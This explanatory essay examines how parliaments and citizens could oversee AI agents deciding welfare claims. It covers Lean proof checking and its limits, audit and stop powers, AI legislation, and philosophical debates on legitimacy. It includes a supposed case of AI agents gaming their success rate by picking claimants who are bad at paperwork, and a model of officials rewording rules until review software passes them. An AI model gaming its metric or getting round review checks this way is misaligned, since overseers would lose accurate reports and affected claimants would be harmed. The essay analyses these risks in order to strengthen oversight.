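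However, the kernel checks only what the code states. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not said that it did. OpenAI presented one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think the computer had checked the whole paper.

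A statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this quickly, but errors can be harder to spot in statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, a successful check shows that the statement in the code has a proof, but not that it means what its author intended.

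The kernel can have faults as well. In July 2026 somebody published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of a separate checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, which developers then fixed. Using two checkers still made cheating harder, but two programs that rarely fail together by accident may do so when somebody searches for a bug in each.

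Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will not accept a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so people don't have to trust Claude for this. They still have to trust the official kernel, the software that turns con-leche into a running program, and the basic axioms of set theory. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

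Most people will never run such a check. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but any expert with a suitable computer can test that authority. Such a computer can be hard to find, and an overseer should not have to borrow one from the company it is checking. Xena's author ran out of memory when trying to check the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

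### Why few public duties can be stated so exactly

A formal check needs a statement with no vague words. "The agency must send every refusal letter at least thirty days before the deadline for appeal" nearly meets that standard, but "The agency must give a reason that the claimant can answer" doesn't, because "a reason that the claimant can answer" is vague. Benefits decisions also depend on questions such as whether two people live as a couple, or whether somebody has made a reasonable effort to find work. Legislators often leave such terms open because they cannot foresee every case, and a definition that settled every case in advance would treat some people absurdly.

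Exact definitions are rare even in computing. The programming language Python has no precise written definition (Andrews and Zhang, 2026, *Formalizing CPython*). Its manual covers normal use, but in odd cases the correct behaviour is whatever CPython, the main program that runs Python, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents write 613,318 lines of Lean to describe CPython's behaviour exactly. This covered only 16% of it and led to 418 bug reports. They could settle what Python does in odd cases by running CPython on thousands of test inputs. A benefits law has odd cases too, but a legislature can't settle what the law should mean that way.

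Proof can still help with the parts of the law that are mostly arithmetic. When the agency's AI agent refuses a claim because the claimant's savings are too high, it could submit the facts it used and the rule it applied. A program short enough for the committee's engineers to read in full themselves could then confirm that the refusal follows. This would catch an agent that looked up the right figure but applied the wrong rule, which outside records of the lookup would not reveal. It wouldn't show that the savings figure was correct, so staff would still need the bank records.

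The same program might catch the fifty wrongful refusals if the agents had misapplied rules that engineers had already written down correctly. But if whoever wrote the rules had not thought of that combination of circumstances, the written rules could well give the wrong answer too, and the program would confirm all fifty refusals as correct.

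## Who holds the tools, and who can act on what they find?

Suppose the 50 wrongful refusals come to light anyway, because one claimant wins an appeal and the committee's staff trace the other 49. The committee now knows what went wrong, but it cannot pay anybody or change the agency's software. It publishes a report in March, the minister replies in May, and the agency installs a correction in September. During those six months the agency wrongly refuses about 25 more people for the same reason.

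An accurate audit helps only if somebody can stop a faulty practice, reverse its results or punish those responsible, and can do so in time. Different people usually hold these powers. A minister can stop the refusals, a tribunal can overturn them one at a time, and parliament can dismiss the minister.

A power to stop can also be too broad to use. If the committee could only halt the whole agency, doing so would make about 19,000 people a week wait for a decision, most of them entitled to money. If it could suspend refusals alone, about 2,900 cases a week would need a decision from a person, and the committee's twenty staff can decide only 1,000. With narrower powers, it could hold back only the refusals that share the faulty combination of circumstances, or make the agency return to the last version of its software that passed an audit. Overseers are more likely to use powers like these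 than one that would leave most claimants without money.

### Three questions and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
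3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new AI too quickly for people to review?

They wrote mainly about AI companies, but they want ministries and hospitals to answer too. An answer counts only if it gives a person's name, a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation. Such an answer is much easier to check than a promise of "robust human oversight". If nobody has tested the stop, the organisation should say so. The benefits agency might answer the first question by naming its head of operations, who has had the power to suspend refusals since 1 March. It could add that she took four hours to do so in a test that the committee watched.

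One of the three measures Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is to record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it, including who made it and who objected. This covers the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. An agent still recovering overpayments under a repealed rule would then eventually stop, even if everyone had forgotten about it.

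Another measure is an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, with the authority to stop any action on a short, published list. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that access alone does not let evaluators stop anything. They want a pooled fund to pay the supervisors, so that no company pays its own.

They also want companies to publish how long each new generation of an AI system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose the agency installs a new version of its AI agents every four weeks, and the committee needs ten weeks to audit one. By the end of the first audit, the agency has installed two more versions. In a year, it installs thirteen versions and the committee finishes auditing five.

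The two numbers do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned with "review debt", the unresolved questions that an organisation carries into its next version, and they do not treat any particular ratio as the point where control is lost. The organisation should therefore announce in advance which checks must be complete before it takes the next step. For the agency, such a rule would also delay a new version that corrects the fifty refusals. The rule therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs, but this would give the agency a reason to call every update urgent.

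Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervision, most of which began as a single rule that one party adopted. The examples show that such rules are feasible, though the paper includes some that failed. The researchers acknowledge that none shows that the same measures would work on AI.

### Why the executive has a head start

Parliament could require all this of the agency, but it would still depend on the executive for information. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive branch unless policy counteracts it. In the United States, the executive has a single chain of command and more tasks to automate than Congress or the courts. Congress has hundreds of members divided by party loyalty.

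A judge can sometimes issue an injunction to stop an unlawful government action while it is still being prepared. If AI agents can finish the action in an afternoon, the people it harms can only sue afterwards, which is harder and may come too late to help them. Parliament could slow the agency down instead of speeding up the courts, for example by requiring a two-week wait before any change that stops payments to more than a thousand people. This would also delay real savings and corrections.

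Legislatures and courts already use AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, mention a French model that helps parliament consider amendments, and judges in Colombia and the United States who have consulted AI. They report that 20% of staff in US state legislatures said they used AI and another 40% were considering it. They argue that AI can spread power or concentrate it, depending on who uses it and for what. Their argument is a fair objection to the idea that only executives gain from AI, but the uses they describe give a legislature little insight into an agency. Drafting amendments with AI requires only the text of a bill, while an auditor needs traces that the agency holds.

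In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and lawmakers and judges would get training and custom tools. Forethought does not expect AI suppliers to do the monitoring, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

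O'Keefe and colleagues raise bolder possibilities, but only as research questions. They ask whether the government's AI agents could inform Congress of abuses without being asked, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. Automatic compliance would remove a familiar way of stalling. But court orders are often open to interpretation, and someone would have to make sure the agents did not obey a forged one.

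These plans face serious objections. Forethought concedes that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. O'Keefe and colleagues list the trade-off between oversight and executive capacity among their open questions. The trade-off is probably mild for a benefits agency, which can easily copy its traces to parliament, and much more severe for an army. Secrecy is also greatest in military and intelligence work, where misuse could do the most damage.

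Better access does not give legislators a reason to use it. If the governing party controls the oversight committee, its members may prefer not to open embarrassing files, while the opposition may want to open only those. One remedy is to let a minority start an audit. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A parliament could give a quarter of its oversight committee a similar right to choose what the auditing AI looks for.

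### When a new government inherits the system

These proposals assume that more records and clearer tests make abuse harder. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that the same records and tests can also make abuse easier after a change of government. Before an agency can use AI lawfully, it has to turn vague laws into stable criteria for what passes review and what needs a closer look. A later government inherits those criteria and can learn how to get past them.

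Suppose a new government wants to cut benefits in regions that voted against it. A rule that named the regions would fail review, so officials draft one requiring tenancy documents that fewer people there have. The review software flags it, so they reword it until a version passes. The records then show a lawful rule that went through the proper procedure. In an agency staffed by people, the government would have had to persuade many caseworkers to apply the rules selectively, and any of them could have refused or told a journalist.

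Peterson models this as a search. If each attempt has a probability p of passing review, doing real damage and lasting long enough to matter, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p) of succeeding, a government that tries ten drafts at each of 20 decision points makes 200 attempts and has an 18% chance of at least one success. If AI-assisted review has spread to 100 decision points, the government can make 1,000 attempts, and its chance rises to 63%.

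Three safeguards seem to follow from the model. The first is to limit how many drafts insiders can submit. With two drafts at each of the 100 points, their chance of success falls back to 18%. The second is to separate the people who review rules from those who put them into effect, so that officials learn less from each rejection. The third is to reverse contested decisions quickly. If faster appeals halved the share of harmful rules that lasted long enough to matter, the chance of success in 1,000 attempts would fall from 63% to 39%.

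Standardising the review also makes open abuse easier to detect, so it can either lower or raise the overall risk of abuse. Suppose an autocratic government has a 40% chance of getting away with open abuse when there are no standard criteria. Some standardisation cuts this to 15% but creates a 14% chance that quiet abuse succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.86, or 27%, which is still lower than 40%. Further standardisation cuts open abuse only to 10% and raises quiet abuse to 26%, so the total rises to 33%. These percentages are invented, but Peterson proves that under the model's assumptions there can be a point beyond which more standardisation increases the total risk.

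Peterson did not test the model on data. The result also depends on how much standardisation reduces the grey area in which a harmful rule can look lawful. Peterson acknowledges in an appendix that the danger fades or disappears if this area shrinks fast enough. The paper suggests a test. If the model is right, then after a change of government, decisions that pass review but provoke public dispute should be more common in agencies where AI-assisted review is widespread and officials get quick feedback from it.

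In the model, records that only help outsiders detect abuse always reduce the risk, so it gives no reason against keeping traces for overseers. The problem is feedback to insiders, so the committee should not let the agency run draft rules or letters through the auditing AI until they pass. It should still publish parliament's rulings on sample letters, because claimants need to know the standard.

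### Who could inspect and block in December 2026

The main new legal powers over AI apply to the companies that develop it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, examine its models, and require the company to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

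Three US proposals would create comparable powers, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who tests the models and what a company must do before release.

| Law or proposal | Who inspects | Who can block a model | Status |
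|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | The Commission | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, though without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Proposed |
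| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, could order emergency halts almost immediately. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

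The power to block a model also depends on having people who can examine it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a US government body that tests AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), requiring models to pass the center's review before release would be effective only if the center had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute suggests that, with roughly five leading companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

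None of these powers was designed to show a parliament whether an agency treats people lawfully. A model could pass every safety test and still refuse claims without giving a reason that claimants could answer, because the agency had instructed it to. If the Commission withdrew the model, the agency could give the same instructions to another one. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, including its logging requirement, cover benefits decisions but do not apply yet. British plans have a similar focus. The guardrail on independent checks in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) covers AI developers but does not mention departments that use AI.

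To fill this gap, Parliament would have to write its own powers into law, such as direct access to the traces, a deadline for the agency's reply, and a right to ask a court to suspend a practice if the agency misses the deadline. Copying the rules for companies would not be enough. The policy writer Leicht wants the US government to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would investigate and report, and the government would decide what to do. That makes sense when the government is overseeing a company, but in an audit of a government agency it would leave the decision to the body under audit.

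### Can citizens use the same tools?

Citizens can sometimes run an audit without waiting for parliament. In Brazil, volunteers started Operação Serenata de Amor in 2016 and paid for it through crowdfunding. Their software, Rosie, searched expense claims by members of the lower house of Congress. It looked for unusually expensive meals, or meals on the same day in towns too far apart, among other irregularities, and posted suspicious claims on Twitter so that others could investigate. The code was public, so anyone could examine how Rosie selected claims.

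Serenata de Amor audited legislators, who are normally the overseers, and needed no permission because the lower house published the expense data. But its volunteers could not make anybody repay money. They could complain to the house and attract publicity, and then they depended on officials or voters to respond.

A benefits agency can't publish its files in the same way, because they contain details of people's health and finances. A journalist could instead ask claimants to send her their refusal letters. If one in ten did, she would have 15,000 letters, including about five of the fifty wrongful ones. Using an AI tool, she might notice that those five people had the same unusual combination of circumstances. Five cases would be enough to start asking questions, but she couldn't use the letters to estimate how often the agency makes mistakes, because the people who sent them aren't a random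 sample. Forethought also proposes systematic freedom-of-information requests about how governments buy and use AI, but expects them to be least effective where the work is classified.

Claimants could use the tools more directly. If parliament offered a free public version of the auditing AI, a claimant could submit the agency's letter and learn whether it gives a reason she can answer. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to keep the government's AI tools from becoming much better than those of individuals, and a shared tool would narrow that gap. But the agency could also use the public version, submitting thousands of drafts to learn what passes. To prevent this, the committee could limit the public version to letters the agency has already sent, with one check per case number. Journalists who wanted to test the tool with invented letters would then need separate permission.

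A claimant must also be able to challenge the auditing AI. If it has upheld the agency's refusal of her claim, she should be able to see which records it relied on and have a person decide the case again without seeing its finding. The tribunal should not count that finding as evidence against her, since the auditing AI may have made the same mistake as the agency. Officials need a similar right when the AI wrongly flags their work.

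Making appeals easier would increase the tribunal's caseload. Suppose 10% of the 150,000 people refused each year now appeal, and the tribunal can hear at most those 15,000 cases a year. If the free tool raised the share to 40%, the tribunal would receive 60,000 cases in the first year, and 45,000 people would still be waiting at the end of it. Unless Parliament paid for more judges, most people who used the new right would be left waiting for a hearing.

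Even with enough judges, people who are ill, homeless or bad at paperwork would appeal less often than others. The law could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the agency to reopen every similar case when one claimant wins an appeal. The auditing AI could search the traces for people with the same combination of circumstances, and the agency would have to decide their claims again without waiting for them to apply. Without such a rule, each of the other 49 claimants would have to appeal to get their money.

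## Is a proven record enough, or must citizens understand the reasons?

Suppose the law does make the agency reopen all fifty cases, and the arrangement then works well for ten years. The audits are accurate, the supplier has no stake in the results, and the agency corrects faults within days. But by then the AI agents and the auditing AI are so capable that not even the committee's engineers can follow their reasoning. None of the five tests for democratic control requires anyone to understand a decision, so this arrangement might pass them all. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough.

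The problem affects some decisions more than others. A refusal applies a law that people wrote, so it should have a reason in that law's terms, such as savings above the limit. If nobody can state such a reason, the refusal is probably unlawful, however good the system's record. A prediction may have no such reason. Suppose the law lets the agency hold back payments for up to three months while caseworkers check by hand a claim that is probably inaccurate. The AI agents choose 5,000 households a year, and the caseworkers find serious errors in 95% of their claims. Each choice depends on a combination of thousands of small details, so nobody can explain why the agents chose one household and not its neighbour.

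### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority could justify accepting the list. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if it helps people act on reasons they already have, a view he calls the service conception.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. People must do better at following the reasons that apply to them by accepting the authority's directives than by judging for themselves. Getting the matter right must be more important than making one's own decision. Finally, people must be able to find out that the first two conditions are met. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who has no opinion about toys still has a reason to obey, because she wants the club to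 run well and the board is better placed to manage the marina.

Citizens similarly have reasons to want benefits to reach the people who qualify and nobody else. If officials serve those reasons better by accepting the AI agents' list than by choosing households themselves, the list meets Raz's main condition. Officials would lose much of the gain if they reconsidered every name, which is why Raz thinks a directive should replace people's own weighing of the reasons behind it. Nobody has to know how the AI agents chose, just as people take medicines because trials showed that they work, without knowing how.

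Placani doubts that people can find out what Raz requires them to know. A good record may give them a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, without showing that it is. This objection matters less to a committee, which has to decide what to do and can keep testing the system. Placani also objects that it is often unclear whether an authority has helped people act on their reasons, and this is harder to answer. For example, if the list catches more inaccurate claims but also frightens eligible people out of applying, the committee cannot tell from the 95% figure whether the agency is serving its purpose better.

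### Judging an expert without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot assess. The novice can use five kinds of evidence, which are how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, whether they have interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

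How well an AI system argues is weak evidence of whether it is right. A novice comparing two experts may notice that only one answers every objection, but Goldman warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is. AI systems can write fluently whether they are right or wrong. In one of the experiments described earlier, people who questioned a single AI adviser became more confident without becoming more accurate.

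Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A citizen who knows nothing about AI can still ask who pays for the auditing AI.

Agreement between experts counts only under certain conditions, which Goldman derives from probability theory. If a guru's disciple repeats whatever the guru believes, the disciple's agreement adds nothing. More generally, when a second expert agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right change as follows:

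new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the first is right) / (chance of agreement if the first is wrong)

The AI agents choose correctly 95% of the time, so a household they put on the list has a 95% chance of belonging there. Suppose the auditing AI approves 99% of the correct choices. If it also approves 99% of the mistaken ones, its approval leaves that probability unchanged. If it approves half of the mistaken ones, its approval raises the probability to 97.4%, and if it approves only 5% of them, to 99.7%. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement can sometimes count as evidence even without independence. The committee doesn't have to settle that question, because it can use the caseworkers' findings to estimate both approval rates.

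Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can often recognise success in a subject she does not understand, because many claims become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people do not. The agency's list is similar, because a caseworker with the right documents can tell three months later whether a claim was accurate.

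Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices need expertise to use these kinds of evidence properly. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, she would have to know how often other mechanics recommend new pads for similar cars. Similarly, a 95% success rate would mean little if 95% of all claims contained serious errors. To find out how common errors are, the agency would also need to check some randomly chosen households.

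According to Levy, people mostly use Goldman's evidence to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the audit office will trust an AI system that the office recommends, and someone who thinks the office is corrupt will not. Levy is mainly concerned with long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which each side has its own experts and some people deliberately confuse the record. An audit can avoid part of this problem if rival parties agree on the test before anyone knows the result. But it is harder to agree on a test of whether a whole policy worked. Levy points out that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

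### Why being right may not be enough

Some philosophers would object to the list even if everyone accepted its record. Rost brings several of their arguments together.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that using this power requires justifications accessible to all of them, which he called public reason. The agency could tell a household only that a system with a 95% success rate had selected it. The household doesn't know what counted against it, so it doesn't know which document might clear it. A defender of the list might reply that everyone can assess the success rate as a reason, just as drivers accept breath tests without knowing the chemistry. But a driver knows that the device measures alcohol, and she can ask for a blood test if she thinks it is wrong.

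David Estlund objects that knowing better than others doesn't entitle someone to rule them. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which diet would suit you, but she has no right to impose it. Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. The court required warnings about the program's limits and allowed it to inform sentences but not determine them. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers, but Estlund's point would apply even to a perfect predictor.

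Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, meaning rule by people who supposedly know best. He thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no group had ever shown itself competent. As Rost observes, a sufficiently capable AI system might have enough knowledge. The case against guardianship would then depend more on virtue, which is harder to test, or on the claim that people should govern themselves even if someone else would do it better.

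Pettit objects that unchecked power dominates people even when those who hold it treat them kindly. Whether that objection applies here depends on what parliament can still do after ten good years. Parliament can vote to abandon the list at any time, but it may have no practical way to do without it if the agency has lost the staff who could choose households without AI. And if nobody can tell when the AI agents are choosing badly, parliament may never see a reason to try.

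Better explanations would not satisfy every critic. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Sorota thinks people want institutions to recognise them as equals whose voices count, which requires participation and a way to challenge decisions. The essay cites a Dutch system for monitoring welfare benefits that led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Because that system was inaccurate as well as hard to challenge, it is stronger evidence that a system's record should be tested than that a good record is not enough.

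### Rost's argument about mental parity

In April 2026 Rost argued that these theories all assume, without having needed to say so, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen could follow it, and others can rely on that citizen to object if it is wrong. Rost then asked what would happen if a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person or institution, held limited authority under a constitution. Rost assumed that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate.

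Rost identifies four failures that would persist however people built such a system, and thinks that institutional design might mend two of them.

| What goes wrong | What Rost thinks it would take to mend it |
|---|---|
| The system's mandate keeps growing | Better institutions, such as limits that an independent body can enforce |
| Everything depends on one system | Better institutions, such as several systems that check each other |
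| Citizens cannot assess the justifications for decisions | A new theory of what counts as a public reason |
| Citizens cannot effectively contest a far more capable power | A new theory of how people can avoid domination |

The mandate could grow without anyone breaking the law. After the list succeeds, parliament might let the AI agents decide how long each hold should last, and later how much each household should receive. In a recession, ministers might let the agents act first and approve their decisions afterwards. Some questions would also fall on the border of the mandate, and the system could always show that it would handle them well. Rost suggests a different remedy for each route: constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the border.

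The other two failures depend on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools may fix. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy, although the model was simple. Rost accepts that if a superintelligent system's reasoning proved only opaque, the problem of public reason would no longer require new theory.

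Rost's strongest reply to Raz is that people need a measure of success to judge results, and somebody has to check that the measure reflects what they care about. Only a far more capable system might be able to check this, and that system could also influence the measure. For example, the AI agents could raise their success rate by choosing people who are bad at paperwork, whose claims contain many honest mistakes, and leaving careful fraudsters alone. Caseworkers would report more serious errors every year even though the agency was doing its job less well. A good journalist might notice in this simple case, but she might not if the measure were more complicated.

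One objection to Rost is that theories which require citizens to understand their rulers will obviously rule out a ruler nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. For instance, central banks mostly pass its accountability test, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails its legitimacy test. These results show that the framework does not rule out everything, but not that legitimacy requires understanding, which Raz's followers would dispute.

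### Does an auditing AI restore parity?

Whether an auditing AI helps depends on what it gives people. If it reports only that the list is sound, the committee has two systems it cannot follow instead of one. The auditor's approval may still be good evidence, as in the calculation above, but it doesn't make the AI agents' reasons easier to assess.

An auditing AI could do more by finding a short explanation that people can check. Suppose it reports that the agents chose a household because its rent payments do not match its declared address. Caseworkers can compare the two records. Even if the records don't match, that may not be why the agents chose the household, because a capable system can find something suspicious in almost any file. Engineers can test the explanation by correcting the address in a copy of the file and running the agents again. If the agents still choose the household,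 the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

This test doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI agents work. But if a choice depends on thousands of small details, no short explanation will pass. Parliament could allow the agency to withhold payments only when an explanation passes the test. Caseworkers could still check the other households on the list, but the agency would have to keep paying those households in the meantime. The agency would recover less money, but it would no longer stop anyone's income for reasons nobody can state.

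That would restore parity in Rost's sense for individual holds, because not every citizen has to follow a decision as long as some can and are free to object. It would not restore parity for a judgement such as whether the whole system of holds makes society better off. An auditing AI might list the main considerations, but people would have to trust it not to leave out an important one.

### Limits on what AI may decide

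*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, from September 2025, proposes limits modelled on US administrative law. Congress gives agencies power over subjects the agencies understand better than Congress or the courts. But it must state a principle to guide the agency and be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Agencies must announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Courts that cannot judge whether a technical decision is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than ones it invented afterwards.

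The proposal would apply similar rules when people use AI to help govern AI. For example, an AI system might research when a company should run a full safety evaluation and suggest a threshold, which an accountable person might then have to accept or reject. People might keep closer control over the most serious matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

Under this approach, the benefits agency's AI agents could estimate how likely each claim is to be inaccurate, while parliament decides how high that likelihood must be to stop a payment. Parliament should also decide whether the agents may consider a claimant's age or birthplace. Like the rulings on sample letters, these are political choices that members of parliament can make without technical knowledge.

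The proposal is a sketch and does not say exactly where the limits should fall. US law is also unsettled, since in 2024 the Supreme Court ended a long-standing rule that courts should defer to agencies' readings of the laws they administer. A larger difficulty is that somebody must be able to enforce the limits. Rost describes how objections from twelve national parliaments forced the European Commission to review a proposed EU regulation in 2012. The Commission could legally have gone ahead after the review. It withdrew the regulation, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. A person who approves an AI system's threshold without being able to assess it would be an even weaker check.

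### Why people feel they lose control

Researchers have measured how people react to some of the problems Rawls and Raz discuss. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work. Others had AI doing it and listed the benefits. A third set described AI and its benefits but added one of three problems: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

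Average trust in government was 3.71 when people read only about the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 when they read the version about officials. But their sense of losing control was also higher, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the three problems pushed trust below the level in the officials version. It also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4, and between 66% and 71% of people then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices the problems and withdraws its support.

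The three problems had similar effects, which suggests that explaining decisions would address only part of what worries people. But the version about officials did not include a paragraph about their failings, so the experiment cannot show whether people mind an unaccountable machine more than an unaccountable department. It also did not test whether an independent audit would reassure them. People's sense of control can also be mistaken, since they may feel in charge of an agency that ignores them or powerless over one they could easily change.

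### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are at least partly factual. Researchers can find out whether the AI agents' reasoning is incomprehensible or only opaque, whether short explanations of their choices pass the test, and whether a good record on past cases predicts success on new ones. Further surveys could show whether audits and appeals restore people's sense of control.

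Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose the agency could replace the AI agents' list with four published rules. The rules would also select 5,000 households a year, but 1,000 of them (20%) would be selected by mistake, compared with 250 (5%) under the AI agents' list. Each household wrongly selected by the rules would know which rule it had triggered and could clear its name within a week by sending the right document. The 250 wrongly selected by the AI agents would have nothing specific to dispute and would wait up to three months to be cleared.

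If 750 of the 1,000 households cleared their names, both systems would leave 250 waiting, and the rules would have the advantage of being understandable. If only 100 did, the rules would leave 900 waiting, 650 more than the AI agents' list. A trial could show which rate is closer to the truth, but not whether sparing 650 households a long wait is worth stopping the payments of 250 others for reasons that nobody can give them. Raz's conditions don't settle this either, because they require people to judge whether getting the answer right matters more here than deciding for themselves. Parliament could choose either system, and a later parliament could reverse the choice as long as the agency still employed people who knew how to run the simpler one.
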